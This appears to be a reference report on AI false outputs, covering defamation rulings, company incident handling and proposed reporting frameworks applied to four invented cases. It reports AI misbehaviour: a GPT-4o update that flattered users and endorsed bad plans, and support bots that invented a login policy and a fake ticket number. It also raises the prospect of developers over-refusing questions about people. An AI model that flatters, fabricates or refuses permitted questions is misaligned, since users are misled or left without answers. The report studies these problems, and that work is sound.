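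Google relied on a 2018 decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that a search engine does not have to act until someone notifies it of an obvious violation. That court had reasoned that a search engine cannot check every page it lists and that the internet would be unusable without search engines. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied, since Google can compare its summary with the pages it is based on, and people can search without a summary. They also refused Google the protection for companies that host other people's content under the EU's Digital Services Act, the nearest European equivalent of Section 230.

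Google's lawyers argued that users can follow the links and already know not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted this might be true but held that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if further research would disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page. The summary was complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that such a summary would be much less useful if everybody had to check every link.

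As in the Aesthetify case, the judges could order Google to stop without finding it at fault, so the publishers did not have to show what anyone at Google knew. The publishers received no compensation. Google had to prove that the most damaging statements were true, and its only evidence was complaints from unidentified customers on review sites.

The order bans eight claims about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The publishers lost on two claims. The first was that they worked with a debt collection company, which the judges did not consider damaging enough to make Google prove it. The second was that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The judges said this claim appeared in neither summary, although a screenshot in the judgment ends with nearly the same words about "a known scam".

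Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) in June that it would appeal. No appeal court appears to have ruled yet, and Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* (2026) lists the injunction as in force.

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view of the same product. A perfume company had objected to AI summaries that listed cheap imitations of its brands. LG Berlin II (2026) held that an ordinary user recognises such a summary as a new format for search results and does not expect the search company to write its own content. It also held that the search company does not determine what the summary contains.

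The Munich and Berlin courts disagree about how people read AI summaries, but their rulings can be reconciled. The Berlin case was about trade marks and unfair competition, and the perfume company did not claim that the AI had invented anything. The perfume company also made clear that its case did not depend on whether the search company had ignored a complaint. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Grünecker, argues that the Berlin approach more closely reflects how AI search works. It also suggests that the Munich court's comments on checking a summary after a complaint may matter more to search companies than its view on whose statements the summaries are.

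### Warnings, complaints and corrections

The courts in *Walters* and the Munich case reached different conclusions about warnings partly because the Georgia judge considered what one well-informed reader understood, while the Munich judges considered what an ordinary reader would understand. The Georgia approach makes sense if nobody believes the statement, because then nobody thinks less of the claimant. But the claimant never agreed to the chatbot's terms of use, and a warning does not protect the claimant if readers ignore it, as Wolf River's customers apparently did.

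The content of the warning matters too. When ChatGPT told Riehl that it could not open the link, he had a reason to distrust the next answer in particular. A notice that appears under every answer does not help a reader tell which ones are false.

When an AI system produces a false statement, nobody at the company may know about it until someone complains. A letter that quotes the statement and explains why it is false gives someone at the company that knowledge. If that person could stop the statement but does nothing, and the system repeats it, the company can no longer say that nobody had noticed the error.

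Adams accepted that Starbuck's letters might have worked this way, but there must still be proof that they identified the statements he is suing over, or something close to them. There must also be proof that the letters reached the people responsible for the AI's answers and that those people could act. The letters were not before the court.

The first step may be the hardest, because a chatbot can invent something new each time. No one could have predicted from a 2023 complaint about a supposed link to a white supremacist that the AI would invent a shooting in 2025. Starbuck could argue that a developer is reckless if it lets its system keep answering questions about a man after learning that the system repeatedly invents crimes for him. That argument seems reasonable, but it stretches a test designed for individual statements.

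In Munich a complaint was not strictly necessary. The judges said a duty to check might begin only when somebody complains, but they did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained to Google by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the publishers to an online form, which they filled in. A similar summary appeared on 10 February, and Google asked for more information on 24 February.

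The summary later changed and warned readers not to confuse the shop with the dubious company. This correction did not prevent the injunction, because the system writes a new summary for each search, so the old claims could return, and Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if they did. A correction may help a developer more in the United States, where failing to make one can be evidence of actual malice.

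### Whether a complaint should start an incident clock

The publishers complained to Google about a false output, whereas EU reporting deadlines start when a developer learns of a serious incident. If the complaint had started the 15-day period in the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, the period would have ended on 17 February, a week before Google asked for more information.

Google probably had nothing to report under the AI Act. The Act's rights category covers only infringements of obligations under EU law, and the Munich judges based their order on German law. They held that the GDPR did not apply because the publishers who sued were companies. Lost sales might count as harm to property, but the publishers did not have to prove any. A false accusation against a living person would fit the definition of a reportable incident more easily, because the GDPR's accuracy rule would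 apply.

There is a good argument for starting the reporting deadline when a complaint arrives. Companies often learn about false statements only from the people those statements harm, and a deadline that starts when the company finishes its own assessment rewards slow assessments. But some complaints are wrong. A business that did run subscription scams would also object to a summary that described them, and an authority could do little with a report that showed only that someone had complained.

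A complaint could instead start a short period for checking the statement against its sources, which the Munich judges thought Google could do. The period for notifying an authority would start once the complaint or the check showed that the statement had probably caused serious harm. A complaint with a screenshot and a cancelled $150,000 contract might start both periods on the day it arrived, if the law counted a loss of that size as serious.

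A reporting law should count a complaint as received when it reaches any part of the company. Courts in defamation cases have reason to ask which individuals knew, because they are judging those individuals' conduct. If a reporting deadline also depended on which individuals knew, a company could postpone it by leaving complaints with its lawyers and not telling its engineers.

### How far developers should be liable

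The Munich judges gave one of the better arguments for holding developers liable. If an AI summary contains a claim that no website made, the victim cannot sue the websites. If the search company is not liable either, or is liable only for obvious violations, the victim may have no remedy. Developers also design their systems and profit from them, so they are better placed than the victim to reduce errors.

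The main argument against strict liability, which Cason accepted, is that even a careful developer would have to pay for its model's errors. Developers might respond by refusing to answer questions about people and companies, even those with accurate and useful answers. Grünecker warns that broader liability could encourage overly restrictive moderation. After *Walters*, the think tank AEI argued that the ruling gives developers a reason to be open about their products' faults.

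Google told the Munich judges that liability would make AI search impossible, but gave no support for this. The claim is more plausible for damages than for orders to stop making a statement. A developer that had to compensate everybody its model misdescribed could face an enormous number of claims, whereas blocking a few specific accusations after a complaint is much less of a burden. German law generally requires fault for damages but not for such orders. The First Amendment makes American courts far more reluctant to ban speech, so claimants there mostly have to seek damages and prove fault.

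The argument about unavoidable errors is also weaker once somebody has complained. The developer then only has to deal with a false statement it knows about, rather than predict every one its model might produce. Even this can be difficult, because a filter that blocks an invented conviction may also block accurate reporting about a real one.

In all these cases, the company that developed the AI also showed the answer to the reader. If a newspaper's chatbot ran on OpenAI's model and invented a crime, the Munich judges' reasoning would apply to both companies, because the newspaper would have chosen to offer the chatbot to its readers and OpenAI would have more influence over how the model worked.

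## What companies treat as an incident

A complaint about a false output usually reaches a company before it reaches a court or a regulator, and the company decides whether to log a bug, close a customer service ticket, open an incident or do nothing. The law seldom dictates that choice, because most false answers fall below the thresholds for mandatory reporting. Companies publish little about how they choose, but their policies and occasional public apologies suggest that they designed most of their incident procedures for other problems, such as outages, break-ins and dangerous content.

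### What published policies cover

Sidhu and colleagues compared the published safety and security frameworks of eleven AI developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight clearly offer bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. Six give users a channel for reporting problems, and about half describe a dedicated process for investigating incidents. OpenAI and Cohere mention incident response plans without explaining how they work.

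Six of the developers also clearly describe monitoring their models' outputs, mostly for forbidden content. Amazon, for example, blocks or modifies outputs that break its rules on responsible AI, which a wrong refund date does not. The summaries of the eleven frameworks also include no severity scale for factual errors.

The survey covers only what companies have published. Many of these frameworks are mainly about catastrophic risks, so a developer could have a detailed internal procedure for factual errors that appears in none of them.

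Bug-reporting rules are more explicit. OpenAI can add entries to the CVE list, a public catalogue of numbered security flaws. In its policy for doing so, OpenAI (2025) excludes "model hallucinations" and asks people to report them through other channels. Under this policy, someone who reports a security flaw can expect an acknowledgement within about three business days and perhaps a public record of the flaw, but someone who reports a hallucination is offered neither.

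OpenAI's original bug bounty also excluded the content of the model's answers unless it had a verifiable effect on security. TechTarget quotes the company's explanation that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs". That is a reasonable objection to paying for them, because correcting one invented date, unlike fixing a security hole, does little to prevent the next one. If every false answer earned a bounty, people could keep submitting them indefinitely.

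In March 2026 OpenAI added a bounty for safety problems. The listed cases include an attacker's text hijacking a customer's AI agent, and the attack must work at least half the time to qualify (OpenAI, 2026). False answers are not on the list. Other flaws may earn a reward if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete remedy. A persistent error in advice about drug doses might meet that test, but a one-off hallucination probably would not.

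Companies can also draw on voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The generative AI profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists twelve risks, including "confabulation", its term for hallucination. The profile's definition of an incident closely follows the OECD's, so a confabulation such as a false summary of a patient's records becomes an incident if it contributes to a wrong diagnosis that harms the patient.

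NIST advises organizations to log and analyse incidents, keep version histories and records of changes, and share information with the other companies involved. It also suggests that they consider guidelines for public incident reporting that set out each party's responsibilities. This guidance is voluntary, so each company decides how serious a false answer has to be to count as an incident.

### Why a fluent falsehood sets off no alarm

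A company can classify only the errors it finds. The best evidence on how companies find them comes from Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for other businesses. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents that Microsoft recorded between June 2020 and February 2024. People such as engineers and customers reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Automated monitors found the rest.

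Such monitors measure whether a service is working by tracking response times, processor use and the share of requests that fail. One monitor in the study opened an incident if more than 4% of requests had failed in the past hour. Suppose a shop's chatbot receives 1,000 questions an hour and an update disconnects it from the returns policy. The monitor would open an incident if 41 requests failed, but not if 200 customers received a wrong deadline and no requests failed, because the model would have run normally and returned a sentence each time.

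Chen and colleagues give other reasons for the high share of incidents reported by people. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service. The generative AI services also had fewer distinct monitors, about 26 for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 for other services.

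The 38.3% figure covers incidents of every kind, including outages, so it is not the share of false answers that people catch. In a smaller sample of high-severity incidents, 14.5% involved invalid output, made up of poor-quality responses (10.7%) and faulty content filters (3.8%). Invalid output includes gibberish, which a worn-out processor can cause and any reader would recognise. Monitors are poorly suited to detecting plausible falsehoods, so people probably find more than 38.3% of those that come to light, but the study doesn't measure this and can't count errors that nobody noticed.

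Microsoft tags incidents as high, medium or low severity, and the high-severity ones typically disrupt service for many customers. This approach works better for outages than for false answers, because an AI can give one patient the wrong drug dose without disrupting service.

Finding the cause takes longer too. On average, the generative AI incidents took 1.12 units of time to bring under control, compared with 0.65 for other services. (Microsoft did not allow the researchers to publish the actual times.) Unexpected output can result from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a coding error or the way a customer used the model. In some cases, engineers advised the customer to reword the prompt or switch to a more stable model. The same bad answer could therefore be recorded as a service fault or a customer's mistake.

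A company could monitor for falsehoods directly by having a second model check each answer, but even a good checker would raise many false alarms. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers a day, of which 100 are wrong, and the checker catches every wrong answer but also flags 1% of the correct ones:

99,900 × 0.01 = 999 false alarms

About nine in ten alarms would then be false, and staff might soon ignore them. A cheaper method is to ask the chatbot a few important questions every hour and compare its answers with the correct ones. That would catch a wrong returns deadline quickly, but only if someone had included a question about it.

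### OpenAI's flattering model

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively agreeable. It praised poor ideas, validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Some of these responses were misleading even if they contained no factual error, because a user could come away believing that a bad plan was a good one. The dates come mainly from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025):

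| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Released the update |
| 27 April | Concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and changed its standing instructions that night |
| 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| 29 April | Published a short notice |
| 2 May | Published a detailed account |

OpenAI took three days to act and five to tell the public. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread complaints from users before the withdrawal, and the software developer and blogger Simon Willison had already heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem. Willison (2025) found the existence of the first notice more notable than its contents.

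In its detailed account, OpenAI refers to an "issue" and admits that releasing the update was "the wrong call". The word "incident" came from Willison, who compared the account to a good analysis of an outage. OpenAI addressed the account to the public and mentioned no notice to a regulator. The company probably had no AI incident report to file, because the EU's Article 55 duty did not begin until August.

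The account also explains why testing missed the problem. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests checked for flattery. The results of its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users. It had also begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. User feedback is therefore a poor way to find errors that please people. A customer wrongly told that she has 60 days to return a coat may well give the answer a thumbs-up.

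Afterward OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when it cannot measure them precisely. It had previously used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to decide on releases. The promise gives false outputs more weight before release, but it does not define when a false answer from a released model counts as an incident.

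### Support bots that invent answers

The same month, users of Cursor, a programming tool made by Anysphere, found that switching between computers logged them out. When they asked why, "Sam" from customer support replied by email that this was expected under a new login policy. Sam was an AI system, and there was no such policy. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, recounts how a user's posts on Reddit and Hacker News spread among programmers, some of whom cancelled their subscriptions.

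The company corrected the claim on Reddit three hours after the first post there, according to dev.ua. Its co-founder Michael Truell apologised on both sites. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes him calling Sam's email "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". The company refunded the user who raised the problem and began labelling AI-written support emails. The three hours are counted from the public complaint, not from the first false email. It is unclear how many customers received the invented policy or whether the company wrote to them individually.

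The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* records the case by its most visible consequence, the cancelled subscriptions. The logouts came from a real software fault that affected slow connections, and support emails were one way for Anysphere to learn about it. The bot's false answer also hurt the company by presenting the fault as a policy, which gave customers a reason to stop reporting it.

A similar problem arose at Facebook in April 2026, when its AI support agent invented a ticket number for a customer (CX Foundation, 2026). Someone who receives a ticket number reasonably assumes that the company has recorded the complaint. If the number is fake, the customer waits for a reply while the company may not know about the complaint. A business that uses a chatbot to receive complaints needs another way to learn about the chatbot's errors.

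CX Foundation also describes a 2026 case in which the customer service bot at Who Gives A Crap, an online toilet paper company, gave out false information. A spokesperson said the company had isolated and addressed the root cause and was still evaluating what role AI should play in customer support. It is unclear how long the bot had been giving wrong information, or whether the company contacted other customers.

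### Notices under contracts and insurance policies

A company may also have to notify its business customers privately about a false output. Suppose a vendor supplies the same chatbot to 300 shops and discovers that it has been misstating returns deadlines. Whether the vendor has to tell the shops depends largely on their contracts, which vary and are seldom public. Software contracts commonly require notice of security breaches, and many include a service level agreement with targets for availability and speed, which a chatbot could meet while giving every customer the wrong deadline.

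The vendor may have promised that the chatbot would follow each shop's documents. A shop could then claim compensation for the error, but the vendor would not necessarily have to announce it. The developer of the underlying model has often promised less. Developers usually warn in their standard terms that outputs may be wrong, and leave the business to check them.

NIST suggests managing the risks of outside AI products by checking suppliers before buying and using service level agreements. An agreement would have to mention false outputs to cover them. It could require a chatbot vendor to tell every shop it supplies within two working days of learning that the chatbot had given wrong information about prices, refunds or safety. It could also require shops to pass complaints to the vendor.

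The law sometimes gives the buyer more leverage. The AI Act requires written agreements between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, and DORA requires banks' contracts with technology suppliers to cover help with ICT incidents. Neither rule gives a shop much leverage, and many of the answers a bank's chatbot invents would not count as ICT incidents.

An insurance policy can require earlier notice than any regulator does. Professional liability policies usually cover claims made while the policy is in force, and many let or require the business to notify the insurer of circumstances that could lead to a claim. For example, a consultant might discover in March that an AI tool invented figures in a client's report. If the policy ends in April and the client sues in May, notifying the insurer in March may bring the claim under the old policy. Without that notice, the old insurer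 may refuse the claim because it came too late, and the new insurer may refuse it because the consultant already knew about the problem.

These policies often forbid the business to admit liability without the insurer's consent, so an apology to the client could jeopardize its cover for the claim. A business that finds a serious false output should therefore call its insurer before drafting a public statement, but it should correct dangerous advice without waiting. It should also check that its policy covers this kind of error. Cyber insurance generally covers security failures, which most hallucinations are not, and some insurers exclude claims that arise from generative AI.

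### Whether it pays to disclose

A company that finds a false output before anyone else does may save money by keeping quiet. Suppose a shop discovers that its chatbot's wrong deadline led it to refuse £80 refunds to 1,500 people. If it tells them all and pays them, the cost is £120,000. If it says nothing and only 75 complain, it pays £6,000. But if the story comes out anyway, the shop might owe the full £120,000 plus £500,000 in legal costs, penalties and lost business. Silence then costs more on average if the probability of exposure, p, satisfies

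£6,000 × (1 − p) + £620,000 × p > £120,000

which is true when p is above about 19%. The amounts are invented, but the calculation shows why companies disclose some errors and not others. For OpenAI and Anysphere, exposure was already certain, so a public statement could only reduce the damage. A shop whose customers each think they misread a deadline faces a much lower risk.

Disclosure can also help people who sue. Mark Walters lost his defamation case against OpenAI partly because he had no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently. OpenAI's account of the flattering model provides that kind of evidence, because the company admits in it that testers had doubts and that it released the update anyway. Someone harmed by that version could quote the admission. American federal courts generally don't accept repairs made after an injury as proof of negligence, because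 doing so would discourage companies from making them, but many don't extend this protection to a company's own analysis of what went wrong. Companies therefore have a reason to run investigations through their lawyers, which can keep the findings confidential, including from other businesses that use the same model.

Silence also carries legal risk, because once a company knows that its AI system is repeating a falsehood, a claimant can argue that later repetitions were reckless, as Robby Starbuck does against Google. The safest course is usually to correct the output and warn the people affected immediately, even if the company postpones a detailed public explanation. This limits the harm without forcing the company to speculate about causes.

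Candour can also improve a company's reputation. Willison criticised OpenAI's first notice as thin and was delighted with the second. But the benefit goes to companies that people are already watching. A vendor that volunteered a list of errors nobody had noticed might look less reliable than its competitors.

The disclosed cases are therefore a poor guide to what companies normally do. OpenAI and Anysphere spoke after users had complained in public, and both have customers who are unusually likely to recognise an AI error and post about it. These cases show how companies respond once an error is public, but not how often they find one first and quietly fix it. Microsoft's internal records contained hundreds of thousands of incidents related to generative AI by February 2024. Most were probably outages, failed deployments and other technical faults, but if even a small fraction involved false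 answers, they would far outnumber the voluntary public accounts.

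## Proposed tests, worked on four false outputs

Companies mostly decide for themselves how serious a false answer is, and few explain how they decide. Researchers and the OECD have proposed more consistent methods. Some cover which events should require a report and others cover what a report should contain, so an organization could combine them.

### What each proposal would make reportable

*AI Incidents*, a CSET paper by Dixon and Frase (2025), proposes the widest reporting duty. It would cover every AI incident, as the OECD defines one, and every near miss, with no minimum severity. Their example of a near miss is a self-driving car that fails to stop at a stop sign when no other cars are at the junction. Reporting would be voluntary for hazards, meaning unsafe conditions that have not yet led to an event. Under this proposal, a shop whose chatbot cost one customer €80 would have to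 tell an authority.

Wei and Heim found a narrower pattern in nine American industries, where mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm, such as deaths and serious injuries, and reporting of near misses tends to be voluntary. They suggest a short notice soon after a severe AI incident is discovered, with details to follow. They don't set a threshold, and they consider it unclear whether lawmakers should define reportable events by their outcomes, by the system's behaviour or with a list of incident types.

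Gomez and colleagues designed their test for a more specific purpose, deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor works through eight criteria:

1. Did AI help cause the event, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, for example for military use?
3. Did a model assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it?
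4. Does the event share a root cause with earlier ones?
5. Has it caused a recognised type of harm, at level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The result is "escalate", "alert" or "discard". Of the ten test incidents, five were "escalate", two were "alert" and three were "discard". "Discard" means only that no international response is needed, so a company may still have to report the event in its own country.

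Gomez and Machado criticize existing law in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, partly because companies can't easily test whether an event meets its triggers. One trigger in the EU AI Act, for example, is an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Before a developer can apply this trigger, somebody has to list the obligations, decide what would infringe each one, and find signs of an infringement in data the developer can see. Gomez and Machado suggest choosing measurable substitutes before anything goes wrong. A company that sells a hiring tool might agree to investigate whenever the pass rate for women falls below four-fifths of the rate for men.

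Measurable criteria still leave a lot to judgement. Gomez and colleagues escalated two test incidents, one about sexual deepfakes and one about psychological harm from chatbots, because the combined harm was severe. But they report that neither incident reached level 4 in any single category when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions. The assessors' own judgement of severity seems to have decided both cases.

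The OECD's framework specifies what an incident report should contain but sets no threshold for when to file one. The OECD started with 88 possible criteria and kept 29. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists only seven as mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. Countries decide who has to report. The date, the name of the system and the number of people affected are all optional, so a complete report about a false refund rule could leave out how many customers received it.

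Sidhu and colleagues don't set a threshold either, but their template handles missing information better. The reporter marks dates, numbers of people and financial damage as known, estimated or unknown. The reporter also describes what the system did in one field and lists suspected causes in another. Affected users and non-users are counted separately, which is useful for false accusations because the victim may never have used the system.

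### Near misses, small harms and uncertain causes

| Proposal | Near misses | Repeated small harms | Uncertain causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and Frase | Mandatory reports | Record how often the harm occurs and how many people it reaches | Record every plausible factor; an independent agency investigates significant cases |
| Wei and Heim | Usually voluntary, without penalties | Company and local channels accept less severe cases than national ones | Report early and amend later |
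| Gomez and colleagues | International alert if they reveal a shared weakness | Assess events with the same root cause together | Proceed with a stated level of confidence |
| Perset and colleagues | Report as hazards | A series of events can be one incident | Choose one or more of six possible links |
| Sidhu and colleagues | No separate category | Record the number of people affected | List suspected factors and revise them |

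The sharpest disagreement is over near misses. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. If AI followed that pattern, 100 harmful events could come with 30,000 near misses, and an authority that required reports of all of them would need a very large staff. But voluntary schemes can fail too. When American regulators copied aviation's confidential reporting system for the railways, only 23 of 800 companies joined. A reasonable compromise is to require reports only of near misses that could have killed or seriously injured someone, which is roughly what EU medical device law does.

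Most of the proposals would show the combined effect of small harms, but a rising total may only mean that more people are using the system. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* offers a useful format for the question, in which an analyst specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. For the shop, the question might be "Among customers who ask the chatbot about returns, how many receive the wrong deadline each week?"

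The proposals largely agree that an organization can report before it is certain of the cause, but they differ in how precisely it must describe the cause it suspects. One of the OECD's six links covers both overreliance and intentional misuse, so a doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion would get the same label as somebody who uses facial recognition to spy on people. The reporter can also add "direct cause", but a hospital and a software company may each prefer the label that implies the other was at fault.

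### A decision procedure

The following procedure is this reference's own synthesis of the proposals and the existing legal duties. No authority has adopted it.

1. **Confirm the falsehood.** Compare the output with a reliable source and note what a reasonable reader would have believed.
2. **Preserve the evidence.** Save the question, the answer, the time, the model version, its instructions and any source documents. Then correct dangerous advice immediately, unless the law requires notice to an authority first. Keep only the personal data that the investigation needs.
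3. **Estimate reach and reliance.** Count the people who received the output separately from those who acted on it. Mark each figure as known, estimated or unknown.
4. **Grade harm and reversibility.** Grade the harm that has happened separately from the harm that could plausibly have followed. Decide whether the people affected can return to a position at least as good as before.
5. **Check for repetition.** Look for other cases with the same cause, including at other customers of the same supplier, and compare the error rate with its usual level.
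6. **Assign roles.** Identify the provider, the deployer, the user and the affected person.
7. **Match the case to a legal duty.** Check the laws for the sector, the type of system and the kind of harm.
8. **Record the reason.** Write down the decision, who made it and when, and which new fact would change it.

The order of the steps is flexible. A bank that may have only four hours to notify its supervisor should make a rough attempt at step 7 first. An error that a colleague caught before anyone relied on it usually needs only a line in the log, unless it could have caused serious harm.

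All four of the following cases are invented and take place in the EU in December 2026.

### A refund rule misstated to 400 customers

A faulty update disconnects an Irish clothes shop's chatbot from the returns policy. Over three months, the chatbot tells 400 customers that they have 60 days to return goods, when the real limit is 30. Fifty of them post their parcels late. Staff accept 20 parcels and refuse the other 30, each worth €80. Eleven customers complain.

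30 × €80 = €2,400

The harm is small, and the shop can reverse it by paying. The shop logs one fault, 400 false answers, 50 late returns and 30 refused refunds. It also tells the chatbot's vendor, which can check whether other shops have the same problem. Then it refunds the 30 customers and writes to the others who got a false answer, some of whom can still meet the real deadline.

The shop has no duty to notify an authority, and that would be equally true if the chatbot had misled 400,000 people.

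The answer could change if the business were a bank and the false rule concerned cancelling a loan. If a faulty update affected a critical service and caused three months of errors and repeated complaints, DORA would probably require the bank to tell its financial supervisor.

### A patient wrongly labelled low-risk

A hospital uses software, which is a medical device, to identify patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software labels a woman low-risk, and she waits five hours for antibiotics and suffers permanent kidney damage. The doctor says he would have treated her within an hour if it had labelled her high-risk.

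One patient received the false label, the doctor relied on it, and nobody can fully reverse the damage. The hospital then checks 300 earlier patients with confirmed sepsis and finds that the software had labelled 15 of them low-risk. The manufacturer's documentation gives a miss rate of 2%:

300 × 0.02 = 6 expected misses

Chance would rarely produce 15, so the software may have a wider fault.

The hospital logs the case, tells the manufacturer the same day and explains the error to the patient. National law may also require the hospital to report the case. The manufacturer has to notify the national medical device authority within 10 days, because the patient suffered an unanticipated serious deterioration in health. The manufacturer can't wait until it is certain that the label caused the damage. Article 73 of the AI Act wouldn't require a second report about the injury.

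If a nurse had entered someone else's blood results and nothing in the software's design had encouraged the mistake, the manufacturer would probably have nothing to report about this patient, though the 15 earlier cases would still need investigating. The report would probably still be due if the doctor had noticed the wrong label in time, because device law also covers dangerous near misses.

### A search summary that accuses a firm of fraud

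An AI summary in a search engine states that a roofing company with 12 employees defrauded its customers. None of the pages it cites mentions fraud. The roofing company complains, and the search company finds that it displayed the claim 1,900 times in four weeks. Two customers have cancelled contracts worth €70,000 and say they did so because of the summary.

The claim was displayed 1,900 times, but the number of readers who believed it is unknown. The harm is only partly reversible, because the search company can remove the claim but probably can't reach everyone who read it. A form that counted only harmed users would show no victims, but Sidhu and colleagues' template would show one affected non-user, the roofing company.

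The search company developed the model and displayed the summary, so it is both provider and deployer. It saves the summary, removes the claim, tests similar searches and replies to the roofing company, which may sue.

The search company probably has no duty to notify an authority, even if Article 55 of the AI Act covers its model. Cancelled contracts don't damage physical property, and data protection law doesn't protect a company's reputation. The search company should record that it treated the €70,000 as lost income rather than harm to property, because a regulator could disagree.

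The answer would probably change if the summary had named the company's owner as a fraudster. The GDPR's accuracy rule would then apply, and a developer that had signed the EU's Code of Practice would probably have 15 days to report to the AI Office, unless the Commission limits this duty to large-scale infringements.

### A wrong medicine dose with no confirmed injury

For nine days, a general chatbot tells 6,000 users that the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller is twice the real one. A pharmacist notices and tells the developer, which finds no reports of injury. Article 55 covers the chatbot's model.

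The developer knows how many people received the answer but not how many followed it. Some were probably just curious, and others would have read the packet. If the share who followed it could be anywhere from 0.01% to 10%, the number of people is between about one and 600. The monitoring framework advises giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, so the developer should write "unknown" in the log, not zero.

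No harm is known, but an overdose could be fatal. The developer saves the faulty version, corrects the answer and messages all 6,000 users that day with advice on what to do if they have taken too much. It also tells businesses that use the same model.

The developer has no duty to report yet, because the AI Act requires serious harm, and the American state laws have much higher thresholds. It should still consider notifying the AI Office and medicines regulators voluntarily. Hospitals and poison centres may see injuries that the developer can't. Gomez and colleagues describe the same problem with weapons assistance and stolen model weights, where the developer can see the danger but can't see the harm that follows, but they don't include bad medical advice among their grounds for immediate escalation.

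The answer would be reversed if even one user went into hospital with liver damage and her chat history showed that she had probably followed the advice. A developer that had signed the Code would then have 15 days to report it, or 10 if she died. Messaging its users makes the developer more likely to learn of such a patient. A company that wanted to avoid reporting would therefore have a reason not to message them, which is a strong argument for requiring reports of dangerous near misses.

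The next table compares current law with three of the proposals. The classifications under the proposals are interpretations, because none of the three discusses these cases.

| Case | Current law | Dixon and Frase | Gomez and colleagues | Perset and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund rule | No report | Mandatory | Discard | Incident |
| Low-risk label | Mandatory | Mandatory | Discard, or alert if hospitals abroad use the software | Serious incident |
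| Fraud claim | Probably no report | Mandatory | Discard | Incident |
| Wrong dose | No report | Mandatory if it counts as a near miss, voluntary if it is only a hazard | Probably alert | Hazard or serious hazard |

### Cost, hindsight and pressure to grade harm low

A small shop with no compliance department could manage the eight steps if most false answers needed only a line in the log. If it found 20 false answers a month and spent two hours on each, the work would take 40 hours. If 18 of them took five minutes each to log and the other two still took two hours each, the total would be five and a half hours. Grouping errors by cause also saves time, since the refund case needs one record instead of 400.

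The hardest step for a small firm is matching the case to a legal duty. A vendor that supplies hundreds of shops could do most of this matching once and give each shop a one-page guide. Governments can help by not duplicating requirements. Wei and Heim note that 22 American federal agencies have at least 45 requirements to report cyber incidents, some of which overlap. Many very small businesses will probably never keep a log, but they should at least pass complaints on to the vendor.

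Hindsight is a more difficult problem, because an ambiguous warning can look obvious after somebody is hurt, and a written decision not to report may become evidence against the company. The best protection is a dated record that separates what the company knew from what it estimated, and that keeps the original entries intact when later findings are added. A reviewer can then judge the decision on the facts available when it was made.

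Such a record doesn't remove the legal risk. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms may keep fewer records because they fear lawsuits. They also cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept their reports out of litigation. Only legislators or courts can provide that protection. A company without records also takes a risk, because it will struggle to show that it acted carefully.

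Step 4 is the most vulnerable to pressure, because the people who grade the harm often work for the business that would bear the consequences of a high grade. Wei and Heim describe how American carmakers under investigation denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One manufacturer later recalled its cars for the problems it had disputed.

A company can reduce this pressure by setting measurable rules in advance. For example, any answer that overstates a safe dose and reaches more than 100 people could go to a doctor outside the product team the same day. The team could still argue about the grade, but it couldn't prevent the review. Writing "unknown" for missing figures also stops people from treating a lack of evidence as proof that nobody was hurt.

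Internal rules won't stop a company that is determined to hide an error, so outsiders must be able to check. Dixon and Frase propose an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board. It would see few of the cases that companies had graded low unless regulators also audited a random sample of decisions not to report.
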